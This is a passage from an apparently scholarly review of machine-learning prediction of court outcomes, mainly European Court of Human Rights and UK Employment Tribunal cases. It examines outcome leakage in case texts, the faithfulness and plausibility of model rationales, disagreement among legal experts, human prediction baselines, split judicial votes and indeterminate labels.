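All three models recognised non-violations about as well as before but labelled most violations "no violation". Their scores fell by only 0.03 or 0.04 on communicated cases, which had never contained such cues.

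This is an inference from two judgments, which are not enough to establish when the format changed or how many of the 2020 test cases used the new one. Researchers could easily check it by sorting the 2020 judgments by the number of their first factual paragraph. If the models failed only on judgments whose facts start at paragraph 1, the format change would explain the failures.

If this explanation is right, much of the gap in earlier years came from the models recognising inadmissibility decisions. That would still be leakage, but it would not show that knowing the result had changed how the Court described the facts. Namazov and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the remaining gap. Their classifier scored 0.77 on final facts from a dataset without inadmissible cases, about 0.1 higher than the best forecasting scores in the 2021 study. The two experiments used different cases and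 training sets, so the remaining gap could easily be larger or smaller, and part of it would still reflect the absence of the state's account.

### Leakage in employment tribunal decisions

Since earlier documents are rarely available, Watson and colleagues kept the text written after the decision and tried to remove the leakage from it. They studied the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers, such as those over unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages, and is not a human rights court. The tribunal hears witnesses itself, so disputed evidence may affect how it writes its facts more than it affects how the Strasbourg court writes them.

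The dataset contained 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, a model received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 tokens. The model had to predict whether the worker had won, lost or received some other result, such as an order to provide more evidence. A language model had written the summaries, with instructions to leave out the outcome. A language model also labelled the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims after reading the full judgments.

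Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law read the same short texts for the test set, predicted each outcome and marked the claims whose text revealed it. Watson and colleagues put a claim in the "leaky" subset if at least one student had marked it, which gave 289 leaky claims and 839 clean ones. Every trained classifier except one that counted single words scored higher on the leaky subset. The researchers suggest that this model could not use the leakage because a phrase such as "judgment for claimant" reveals the result only as a whole.

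This comparison has two weaknesses. The leaky claims may have been easier to predict for reasons other than the leak. For example, if the tribunal struck out a claim for lateness, the result might be obvious and the summary might also mention it. The students also had to choose "none" unless the text stated the outcome explicitly, so subtler hints probably remained in the clean subset.

The researchers therefore also experimented on the features of their best model, which used three-word phrases. They gave DeepSeek, a large language model, the 5,000 phrases in its vocabulary and asked which ones plausibly revealed the tribunal's decision. DeepSeek picked out 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The researchers then made three changes, each of which tests something different:

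- They trained a model on the 200 suspect phrases alone, to see how far those phrases could go without any other text.
- They left the original model as it was but masked the phrases in the test claims, to see how much it relied on them when making predictions.
- They removed the phrases before training a new model, to see whether it could learn to manage without them.

| Model | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
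|---|---|
| Original model, full text | 62.3 |
| Trained on the 200 suspect phrases only | 56.1 |
| Original model, phrases masked in the test claims | 60.9 |
| Retrained without the phrases | 61.6 |

The PhD students scored about 51, less than the model that used only the 200 phrases. Watson and colleagues rightly refuse to conclude that their models reason better than lawyers. But leakage alone is not a good explanation for the students' lower score, because they read the same text and could use any giveaway they noticed. Unlike the trained models, they had not studied the results of 32,000 other claims. A trained model can learn how often claims for unpaid wages succeed, or how often a certain phrase appears in losing claims, and apply those frequencies consistently. DeepSeek, which also lacked that training, scored below the students when given no examples (47) and above them when given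 five (54).

The students also worked quickly (the guidance suggested about a minute and a half per claim), and an 80-token summary leaves out most of what a lawyer would want to know. Their score shows how hard it is to predict outcomes from these summaries, but it is weak evidence of how well lawyers would do with the case file. Law students who read much fuller accounts of the facts in the Court's Article 6 cases also found it hard to predict the results.

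### Sufficient cues and necessary cues

A cue is sufficient if a model can predict well from it alone, and necessary if the model cannot predict well without it. Wet umbrellas in a hallway are sufficient evidence of rain, but they aren't necessary for someone standing next to a window.

The score of 56.1 shows that a model could get most of the way to the best score from the suspect phrases alone, without any description of what the employer did. Always answering "lost" would score only about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset.

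But the models predicted nearly as well without the phrases. The original model lost only 1.4 points when they were removed from the test claims, and the retrained model came within 0.7 points of the original. Watson and colleagues describe the 1.4-point drop as evidence that the model relied on the phrases. It probably did to some extent, because it had given some of them very large weights. With 1,128 test claims, though, chance alone could move a score by a point or two. Comparing models on the same claims reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

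A small drop also doesn't show that the original model made little use of the phrases. If a text contains two signs of the same result, a model can use both and still answer correctly when one is removed. The phrases overlap, too. "Claimant failed to show" contains both "claimant failed to" and "failed to show", and a list that includes only the first may leave the second available to the model.

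The retrained model could have scored 61.6 by using legally relevant facts or by using leakage that was not on the list. Watson and colleagues conclude from this that models can extract "genuine legal signals" once the shortcuts are gone, but the score is compatible with both explanations.

To check the quality of the list, a law professor and a law PhD candidate each classified 30 of the phrases without knowing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73 percent. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67 percent and with the professor on only 53 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. Even experts who share a definition of leakage can disagree about whether a three-word phrase reveals a result, especially when they see it out of context.

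The list also seems to contain phrases that are not leakage. Watson and colleagues give the example "unauthorised deduction from", which pointed towards a win for the worker. An unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, and a worker would use those words on the first day of the case. Lawyers also have good reason to consider the type of claim when they estimate its chances. The score of 56.1 may therefore include some information that a forecaster could properly have used, so it is an uncertain measure of how well leakage alone can predict outcomes.

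Spangher and colleagues had similar trouble finding leakage in their American cases. They had a language model try to identify the winner from the facts of each case, and revised their method of extracting the facts until this check found no genuine leaks. They then checked which words were more frequent in won or lost cases across the whole dataset. This turned up traces of settlements and stock statements about sending a case back for a new decision. No single case had looked suspicious, but the phrases recurred across many cases, and a classifier learns from such patterns.

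The researchers read 60 cases by hand and found a problem that neither check had caught. In one group of 20, the language model that extracted the facts had invented them for five cases. The original documents were short forms in which the parties agreed to send the case back, and they contained no facts. Four of the five cases had the same outcome, so the invented story had become a cue to that outcome. The researchers removed 2,639 cases that came from such documents, 94 percent of which had that outcome. A language model also wrote the summaries in the employment tribunal study, and a list of suspect phrases would not catch an invented fact, because it looks like any other fact.

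## Whether models rely on the passages lawyers rely on

Deleting phrases only tests for cues that researchers already suspect. They can instead start from a prediction, find the passages it depends on, and ask a lawyer whether those passages are good grounds for the result. Researchers call these passages the model's rationale, and use the same word for the passages a lawyer marks as supporting an outcome.

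### Extracting a rationale and measuring it

A classifier outputs a probability for each label but no reasons, so researchers have to work out which words affected the prediction. The most direct way is to delete a word, run the classifier again and see how far the probability drops. This takes too long for a text of several thousand words, so many methods estimate each word's effect from the network's gradients or attention scores and keep the highest-scoring passages. Researchers can also build a model that selects some paragraphs and predicts from those.

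A rationale is faithful if the prediction depends on it, and plausible if a lawyer would accept it as a ground for the outcome. Suppose a classifier labels the prisoner's late complaint "non-violation" because the text contains the word "represented". That word would be a faithful rationale but not a plausible one. The missed deadline would be a plausible ground for dismissing the complaint, but the prediction didn't depend on it.

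Researchers usually test faithfulness with two measures. Sufficiency is how well the classifier's prediction holds up when it reads only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction weakens when it reads everything else. Namazov and colleagues use versions that take a blank text as the baseline. Apart from a cap on extreme values, they work like this:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{p(\text{rationale only}) - p(\text{blank})}{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{blank})}$$

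$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without rationale})}{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{blank})}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the label the classifier chose for the full text. Suppose the classifier gives the editor's case a 0.90 probability of "violation", and a blank text 0.50. Passage A reports that the national court refused to look at the contract, and this refusal appears again later in the facts. Passage B gives the amount the editor had to pay, which appears only once.

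| | *p* from the passage alone | *p* without the passage | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Passage B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure can disagree about which of two explanations is better. They argue that this need not be a measurement error, because highlighting a passage can mean either that the passage is enough to support the prediction (sufficiency) or that the prediction depends on it (comprehensiveness).

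### Early comparisons with an expert and with the Court

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, built paragraph selection into the model. It scored each paragraph of the facts between 0 and 1, dropped those at 0.5 or below, and made its prediction from the rest. In training, they penalised it for departing from a target of keeping 30 percent of the paragraphs. The best version also had to select paragraphs that were more useful than a random selection. The task was to predict which articles the applicant had *alleged* the state had violated, so a good rationale would show what the complaint was about, not who should win.

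This version had an F1 score of 72.8 on the full text, 70.5 on the paragraphs it selected and 55.9 on the ones it dropped. The selected paragraphs were clearly more informative, but the dropped ones still contained a lot of useful information. The model also combined information across paragraphs before selecting among them, so the selected paragraphs probably carried some information from the dropped ones.

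A legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases, which Santosh and colleagues later reused. About 54 percent of the model's top choices matched the expert's, compared with 35 percent for random choices. In *Kaimova and Others v. Russia*, the expert marked paragraphs showing that the authorities had ignored a risk to the applicant's health. The model instead chose one in which the applicant told the authorities about past illnesses and they provided medication. In a Montenegrin case about slow proceedings, it chose mentions of appeals to higher courts over the paragraphs that showed how long the proceedings had taken. In both cases, the model's choices were on the right topic but left out the facts that supported the complaint.

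The overlap is a harsh measure, though, because a model that missed some of the marked text might still give a convincing rationale. The expert noted that part of the text alone could justify an allegation. In one Croatian case, the expert marked 10 of the 15 paragraphs, while the model, trained to keep about 30 percent, chose five.

In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) used a classifier that predicted, for each article, whether the applicant had won, lost or never alleged a breach. It recognised only 10 percent of the failed claims. They scored each paragraph's importance to the prediction with integrated gradients, the method Santosh and colleagues had used, and with contrastive explanations, which identify what separates the predicted label from one alternative. They then compared the scores with the paragraphs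 that the Court had cited in its reasoning. The correlations were close to zero, with absolute values between 0.003 and 0.094.

The Court's citations are an imperfect standard. The expert in the 2021 study found that they left out relevant paragraphs and included some that the Court had cited only for technical reasons. But the 2021 model matched them noticeably better than chance, so flaws in the standard are unlikely to explain the whole result. The easier task and the built-in selection may have helped that model.

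Staliūnaitė and colleagues also looked at a custody case in which the classifier correctly predicted that the fair-trial claim would fail. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph was about the father not submitting the required documents, which supports that outcome. The second was about the person looking after the child refusing to cooperate, which the researchers read as supporting the opposite outcome. They consider such explanations contradictory and of little use to a lawyer. However, a judge also has to consider facts on both sides, so the ranking would be more useful if it showed which outcome each paragraph supported.

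Their last method, concept erasure, removes a legal concept from the classifier's internal representation of a case and checks whether its predictions get worse. They found no statistically significant change and concluded that such models are "not reliably grounded in legal reasoning". The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The largest fall in F1 they report is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not small, but they seem to have tested on only a few dozen cases. For 11 of the 20 concepts related to Article 6, the program meant to detect the concept had an F1 score of 0 on the test cases even before erasure. Either the classifier had never encoded those concepts or the detector had seen too few examples to find them.

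### A lawyer's review of ten cases

Namazov and colleagues asked a lawyer to judge the rationales directly. They used two methods to extract the rationales from the classifier they had trained on their corrected dataset.

Masked Rationale Creation (MaRC) gives every word a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until it finds a good selection. In simplified form, it minimises

$$-\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{kept words}) + \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{removed words}) + \text{penalties}$$

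The first term is low when the kept words are enough to make the prediction, and the second is low when the removed words are not enough to make it. The penalties discourage long or scattered selections.

Flexible Instance-Specific Rationale Extraction (ISR) uses seven ways of scoring words, including attention, integrated gradients and random scores. For each case, it tries every scoring method with passages of different lengths and keeps the combination of method and length that selects the text whose removal changes the prediction most. The researchers set a minimum length of five tokens and allowed several passages per case, since a single passage would rarely justify a legal decision.

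They then chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. Expert A read the facts, knowing the article and the outcome, and marked the passages that supported that outcome. Expert B received three sets of passages for each case, one each from Expert A, MaRC and ISR, without the surrounding text. For each set, Expert B decided whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. Neither expert knew the cases beforehand.

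| | Random passages | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| F1 from the rationales alone (0.77 on full text) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| F1 from the text without the rationales | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Cases in which Expert B found the rationales neither supportive nor sufficient | not judged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC scored best of all the methods tested on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but its rationales failed both of Expert B's tests in most cases. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". Expert B wrote of one set from ISR, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

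Expert A had mostly marked whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which kept the order of events clear. The researchers report that Expert A's passages were far more sufficient than MaRC's, although they contained fewer tokens in total (3,959 compared with 5,183). MaRC's lower sufficiency was therefore not due to selecting too little text overall.

### Whether the model or the extraction method is at fault

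Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions lack genuine legal grounds. Their experiment shows that a lawyer could not use most of these rationales to justify a decision, but it is weaker evidence about what the classifier relied on. Even if the classifier had used the right facts, the extraction method could have returned broken fragments. For example, if the method highlighted "did not look at" but cut off "the contract", Expert B would have to reject the passage.

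The fragments are also less random than they look. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, all 25 passages that ISR extracted contain a full stop, and 14 contain a paragraph number, as in "agreement . 7 . on". The classifier may have relied on the numbering, like the model that Santosh and colleagues tested, or the scoring methods may favour punctuation. Rerunning the classifier without the paragraph numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

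Older experiments on other texts give reasons to doubt both the models and the methods used to identify which words they rely on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data so that they knew which words a model should depend on. Some popular methods for scoring words by importance did badly at finding even simple shortcuts. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues mostly blamed the models instead. They repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. When they had reduced a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on to the word "did", the model gave the same correct answer with more confidence. People did much worse with the shortened questions than with the full ones.

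A sound model should have low confidence on nonsense input, so this is a fault. But it does not show that the model relied on the word "did" to answer the full question. MaRC searches for words that keep the classifier confident, so it could find similar nonsense in a judgment.

The faithfulness scores are inconclusive. MaRC searches for selections that are sufficient and comprehensive, so it has an advantage on scores that measure those qualities. ISR looks only for passages whose removal affects the prediction, and it scored well on comprehensiveness but little better than random on sufficiency. Even removing random passages gave a comprehensiveness score of 0.45, so part of the effect of removing passages may come from damaging the text.

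Other measures also rank the methods differently. The passages with the highest attention scores alone gave an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for MaRC's. The researchers also removed each method's highest-scoring words from all the texts and trained new classifiers on what remained, so that texts with gaps would not differ from the training data. On this test, ISR did better than MaRC and attention did best. Results also depend on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) reports that the same extraction method scored 0.75 for comprehensiveness on one review classifier and 0.44 on another.

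Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, MaRC's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, and the difference between seven and nine failures could easily be due to chance. The researchers tried replacing Expert B with three older language models, but the models' agreement with the lawyer was too weak and uncertain to allow a larger study.

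The pilot work is some evidence that Expert B was not unusually strict. Legal experts judged individual passages from five other cases, and a majority found only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supportive. A single passage is less likely to convince than a full set, but these numbers are very low.

Researchers could improve the test by expanding each fragment to the full sentence before a lawyer sees it. They could also skip highlighting and change one fact at a time, as Steging and colleagues propose. For *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal judgments, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases and checked whether the model's prediction changed.

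### How far two experts agree

Comparing a model with a lawyer is informative only if another lawyer would have marked similar passages. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues gave two human rights experts the facts of 40 cases and the articles the applicants said had been violated. One expert had worked as a case lawyer at the Court, and the other was a law professor who had been a trainee there. For each of the 76 allegations in these cases, the experts predicted the outcome and marked the words that supported their prediction. The researchers did not tell them the actual outcome, because an expert who disagrees with a judgment may have trouble marking good reasons for it.

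They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.24, and no allegation had a kappa above 0.56. The average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373. A kappa of 0.24 then means that they marked roughly 150 words in common, compared with about 65 expected by chance. They agreed on about 80 percent of all words, but mainly because both left most of the text unmarked.

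The researchers sorted the possible reasons for disagreement into two groups. Some concern the material:

- The law may allow more than one interpretation, since the Convention is worded in general terms.
- The facts may be repetitive or confusing, partly because different members of the Registry write in different styles.
- The experts may not know enough about the complaint, such as which allegation is the main one.

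The others concern the experts. They may make careless mistakes, have different training or opinions, or change their minds as the case law develops.

To test some of these reasons, the researchers compared the average kappa for allegations with and without certain features.

| Feature | Kappa without it | Kappa with it |
|---|---|---|
| The Court's database left the allegation out of its summary data | 0.28 | 0.09 |
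| The allegation concerned Article 6 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| The judges had not been unanimous | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| The Court had listed the case as especially important | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The allegations missing from the summary data tend to be secondary. The experts said they needed to know which allegations were secondary and which of the several guarantees in Article 6 was at issue. Agreement was also lower when the facts had more paragraphs. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from vague instructions, and better information about the complaint might reduce it.

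The experts agreed more on cases that had divided the judges, although legal uncertainty was expected to reduce agreement. The researchers suggest that the law on those points may have become settled since the judgments. They also report that experts who predicted different outcomes agreed more on the relevant words. This is possible because two lawyers can consider the same fact decisive but interpret it differently. However, one sentence in the paper says that the researchers coded matching predictions as 1, which would reverse the result.

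The experts agreed only weakly with each other, but the models agreed with them even less. The six classifiers the researchers tested had an average kappa of about 0.12 with one expert and between 0.09 and 0.10 with the other, at most about half the kappa between the experts. Giving the classifiers the text of the relevant article raised their macro-F1 from about 75 to 81 but hardly changed their agreement with the experts.

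This does make a low overlap with one expert's markings hard to interpret. If one of these experts had been the standard, the other would have scored only 0.24. The ten-case review partly avoids this problem because any set of passages that supported a violation and gave enough information would have passed. But the review relied on Expert B alone, and half of its cases concerned Article 6, where the two experts in the earlier study had agreed less than they did on the other articles combined.

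## Whether the facts settle the outcome

Two lawyers can mark different passages of a case and still agree about who should win. It would be a bigger problem if a competent reader could not work out the result from the facts section. A model that scored highly on such cases would have to be using something other than legal reasoning from the facts.

### Students who predicted fair-trial cases

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, gave people the same task as the models. They recruited 41 final-year students, 11 in computer science and 30 in law. Ten of the law students had taken a course on the Convention or worked on an earlier project about Article 6 cases. The students read the facts sections of Article 6 cases from 2015 onwards. They first read what had happened to the applicant and answered "violation" or "no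 violation". They then read the part on the relevant law and answered again.

After two hours of training, each student worked for eight hours over four days. They saw no results during the first half, then studied eight solved cases and continued working. Nineteen students also received a model of the legal test for Article 6, a tree of issues and factors like the one in Collenette and colleagues' program.

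The students were right 51 percent of the time. The Court had found a violation in 60 percent of the cases they read, so they would have done better by always answering "violation".

Because accuracy depends so much on the mix of outcomes, Mumford and colleagues relied mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

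*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of violations and non-violations that the reader labelled correctly. *FP* is the number of non-violations labelled "violation", and *FN* the number of violations labelled "no violation". The MCC is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the answers are unrelated to the outcomes, and −1 if every answer is wrong. A reader must do well on both outcomes to get a high MCC. In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij point out that always answering "violation" on their dataset of the Court's cases gives an accuracy of 82 percent and an F1 score of 0.90, but an MCC of 0. A classifier that correctly labels 62 of 77 violations and 15 of 23 non-violations has an MCC of 0.42.

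| Students | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 0.09 |
| Computer science | 49% | 0.06 |
| Law, no study of the Convention | 53% | 0.12 |
| Law, with study of the Convention or Article 6 cases | 48% | 0.07 |
| Without the model of the legal test | 51% | 0.07 |
| With the model of the legal test | 51% | 0.10 |
| Before the solved cases | 51% | 0.05 |
| After the solved cases | 51% | 0.13 |

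Students who had studied the Convention did no better than the others, although with only ten of them the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. The model of the legal test made no significant difference to the scores, but students who had it got through more cases. The improvement after the solved cases was statistically significant, but it may have come from the examples or from four hours of practice.

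The accuracy, MCC and share of violations imply that the students answered "violation" only about a third of the time. They labelled roughly 38 percent of violations and 71 percent of non-violations correctly, possibly because facts sections often report why national courts rejected the applicant's complaints. A student who doesn't know how often the Court disagrees with national courts may find those reasons convincing.

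*Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, a later paper by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, reports that the students' answers agreed with each other only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25. The same figures imply that they agreed even less with the Court, with a kappa of about 0.08. The students therefore seem to have responded to some of the same things in the facts, but those things had little to do with how the Court ruled.

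In an easier task described in the same paper, 27 law students read the Court's legal assessment and recorded which factors in the tree the judges had found present or absent. They agreed about 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. These students had more thorough training, so the comparison between the two studies is imperfect. But the difference fits the high accuracy of Collenette and colleagues' program, which also started from the judges' findings, while the students who predicted outcomes had to make those findings themselves.

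Legal guidance may help a model more if it has already been trained on a lot of law. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, asked seven language models to predict 13 cases about freedom of assembly. Giving the models relevant parts of the Court's guidance brought their predicted outcomes and reasons significantly closer to the Court's. However, 13 cases is a very small sample, and some of the models' training data may have included the judgments.

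### From the students' scores to surface cues

The student experiment could support an argument that models rely on surface cues:

1. Competent readers cannot tell from the facts section who won.
2. Models can tell, from the same text.
3. The models must therefore be using something in the text that is not a legal ground.

Establishing the first premise would take more expert readers than these students. They spent about 11 minutes on each case, more than a quarter had no legal education, and none had the experience of a lawyer who works at the Court. Mumford and colleagues deliberately gave them little training, to resemble how a model learns from data without expert guidance, and accept that true experts might do much better. The results show only that a law degree and a short briefing are not enough to predict these cases from the facts.

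The second premise is also uncertain because the researchers did not run a model on the students' cases. By contrast, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) collected human predictions for employment tribunal cases to compare with those of models. For the Strasbourg Court, the nearest comparison is a model that Steging and Zbiegień trained on Article 6 cases from before 2015 and tested on 871 Chamber cases from 2015 onwards. Its MCC was 0.14, about the same as the students' after they had seen eight solved cases.

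Models do much better when their training data include cases from the same years as the test cases. In the study of design choices, Steging and colleagues mixed cases from all years. On Article 6 cases split evenly between violations and non-violations, a support vector machine was right 77 percent of the time, which corresponds to an MCC of about 0.54. (The paper lists 0.31 for Article 6, which is impossible at that accuracy. Its MCC figures appear to be shifted one column to the right.) The two experiments used different models and somewhat different data, so the passage of time may not explain the whole gap between 0.54 and 0.14. But anyone who cites the high scores as evidence that models beat law students should explain why the advantage nearly disappears on later cases.

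A model trained on thousands of cases can learn real regularities, so the conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Suppose a national court takes nine years to decide a simple dispute over a fence. Article 6 requires a hearing within a reasonable time, so the nine years are a legal ground for finding a violation. A model can estimate from hundreds of examples how many years the Court tolerates, which a student who has never seen a solved case can't know. The model would then predict better than the student by using the length of the proceedings, which is the legally relevant fact.

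Other regularities are just as real, but a judge could not give them as reasons for a decision. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a model that learned the preferences and legal commitments of US Supreme Court justices and correctly predicted 82 percent of the cases in a recent term. A forecaster can use the fact that a justice usually sides with the government, but the justice could not cite that record to justify ruling for it again.

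The students failed even though they read facts that the Court had finalised with its decision, where they could have seen any obvious giveaway. So if the drafting reveals the result, it probably does so through patterns too faint to notice without studying many cases, such as slightly different ways of describing a hearing.

A better experiment would give the same recent cases to a model and to lawyers with years of experience at the Court. The lawyers would answer first from the facts alone, then with the main precedents, and finally with both parties' submissions. If they did well from the facts alone, the first premise would be false. If they did well only with the submissions, the facts section would lack something they needed, and a model's success without that information would be much more suspicious.

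### Claims that fail

If readers can sometimes tell from the facts who won, failed claims are a better test than successful ones of whether a model has learned the limits of a right. For example, Article 10 protects an editor who printed a documented story about the mayor's cousin, but not one who made the story up. A model that associates newspapers and defamation suits with violations gets the first case right. To get the second right as well, it has to use the fact that the story was invented, because the topic is the same.

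In precedent-based law, each result also affects later cases. Valvoda and colleagues call a successful claim positive precedent, because it extends a right to new facts, and a failed claim negative precedent, because it narrows the right. A lawyer for the state needs negative precedents at least as much as positive ones.

The researchers compared several models on two datasets, one with the full set of claims and one with only the main claims. The table gives the best F1 score out of 100 in each group, so the scores in a row can come from different versions of the model.

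| | Successful, all claims | Failed, all claims | Successful, main claims | Failed, main claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models | 75 | 10 | 66 | 2 |
| Models that also learned what applicants had claimed | 77 | 24 | 67 | 15 |

The second group did better on failed claims, though the researchers did not think these models had learned more law.

They attribute the low scores to how judges use precedent. A judge who follows an earlier decision says that the new case is not substantially different, while a judge who departs from it has to *distinguish* the new case by identifying a difference that matters in law. They think most failed claims result from distinguishing, because the applicant's lawyer will have built the claim around favourable precedents. Successful claims may therefore resemble one another in a way that failed claims do not.

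For example, *Shuruk v. Switzerland* and the German caning case, *Wetjen*, both involved religion, alleged violence in the family and state intervention. In *Shuruk*, a mother resisted an order to send her child to the father, who had joined an ultra-Orthodox movement and whom she accused of domestic violence. The Court found a violation in *Shuruk* but not in *Wetjen*. Valvoda and colleagues think a human lawyer would find it fairly trivial to see the difference, which is that the German authorities had acted to protect the children from their parents. A model that compares vocabulary could easily miss this.

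This explanation is plausible, but their own example counts against part of it. *Wetjen* also resembles *Süss*, where the divorced father's claim failed, so a judge could reject the claim in *Wetjen* by following precedent. Aletras and colleagues had also found a typical kind of failed claim: complaints about long prison sentences under Article 3. To test the explanation, researchers would need to separate the claims that failed because the Court distinguished a favourable precedent from those that failed because it followed an unfavourable one, and compare the models' scores on the two groups.

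A good score on failed claims isn't enough either. The students recognised most of the non-violations because they answered "no violation" so often, and a program that always gave that answer would get every one right. A fair test needs successful and failed claims that involve the same right and similar facts. It also needs a measure, such as the MCC, that penalises errors in both directions.

### When the judges disagree

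Perhaps some outcomes are hard to predict because the law does not settle them. Raina and colleagues mention genuine ambiguity as one reason a model's prediction may differ from the Court's decision. On their Article 10 cases, GPT-5.4 was right 77 to 82 percent of the time, while always answering "violation" would have been right 77 percent of the time.

The judges' votes are one way to measure such ambiguity. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, extracted the votes from about 11,000 of the Court's cases, which contained 17,604 alleged violations. The judges split on only about 7 percent of these allegations. In around 60 percent of the split Chamber votes, a single judge disagreed with the other six. Earlier studies found that the judge elected for the respondent state dissents more often than colleagues when the Court finds a violation, so some lone dissents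 may reflect who sat on the case more than how unclear the law was.

Judges who have the whole file, the precedents and a chance to discuss the case therefore nearly always agree. This makes it unlikely that the students did badly mainly because the law had no answer. But the cases were less clear than the unanimity suggests, because Committees must decide unanimously and judges in a Chamber vote after hearing each other's arguments. Seven judges who voted without discussing the case would probably split more often.

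Xu and colleagues also tested whether cases that divided the judges were harder for a model. They gave a BERT-type model the facts and the list of alleged articles. Its hard macro-F1, which counts only articles that the applicant had alleged, was 69.3 out of 100 on the unanimous decisions and 53.7 on the split ones. They also measured how much the text helped the model in each case:

$$\text{usable information} = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{correct outcome} \mid \text{text})}{p(\text{correct outcome} \mid \text{blank})}$$

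The second probability comes from a copy of the model trained on blank texts, which can learn only how common each outcome is. The average was 0.77 for unanimous decisions, so access to the text typically multiplied the probability of the correct outcome by about 1.7. For split decisions it was −0.12, so the text slightly lowered that probability on average. However, evenly divided decisions were not noticeably harder for the model than those with a lone dissenter.

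Disagreement among the judges still explains few of the model's errors, most of which must have come from cases in which the judges were unanimous. Only 112 of the 1,575 alleged violations in the test set had split votes, and leaving them out raises the score from 68.0 to just 69.3.

The researchers also looked for case features associated with more evenly divided votes. Judges were slightly more divided when the respondent state was a strong democracy. The paper also reports more division when the applicant was vulnerable, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the published 0.006, so this result may be due to chance. The Court's "key cases", which often raise new legal questions, divided the judges slightly less than other cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that the Court may prefer to give this status to judgments on which its judges agreed.

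Datasets treat the majority's decision as the correct label. In one fair-trial case, the Grand Chamber found no violation by nine votes to eight. The label is "no violation", just as it would be if all 17 judges had agreed, even though one changed vote would have reversed it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases have a right answer, which judges can find by interpreting the law properly. If he was right, the majority may have missed it, and a model that predicted "violation" would be marked wrong even though its answer might be legally correct.

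Researchers could instead train a model to match the division of votes, so that it is less confident when the judges disagree. Xu and colleagues tried this by training a model on the share of judges who had voted for a violation. On split decisions, the model's estimated probability of a violation still differed from the actual vote share by about 41 percentage points, almost the same as before. The vote share is also a debatable target, because a six-to-one vote does not mean that a different seven judges would have reached the same result six times out of seven.

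### Cases without a settled answer

Some cases end without a ruling on the merits. If a government pays an editor €8,000 to settle, no judge decides whether the state violated Article 10. If a court dismisses a prisoner's complaint about a beating because it was filed late, the label "non-violation" can mean only that the prisoner lost.

Steging and Zbiegień call this problem label indeterminacy, meaning that somebody's intervention affected the result and nobody can know what would have happened without it. For example, if a judge denies a defendant bail, we never find out whether the defendant would have come back for the trial. Researchers can leave such cases out, but the remaining ones may then be unrepresentative, since parties do not settle at random. If researchers keep the indeterminate cases, they have to guess the labels.

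Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the guess matters. They treated the Grand Chamber's Article 6 decisions as the truth and the Chamber's as uncertain, since the Grand Chamber might have decided those cases differently. They labelled the Chamber cases in nine ways and trained seven models on each set of labels. The table shows the average MCC for seven of the nine labelling methods.

| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | MCC on Grand Chamber cases | MCC on Chamber cases |
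|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's decision | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Leave out all Chamber cases | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 0.23 | 0.01 |
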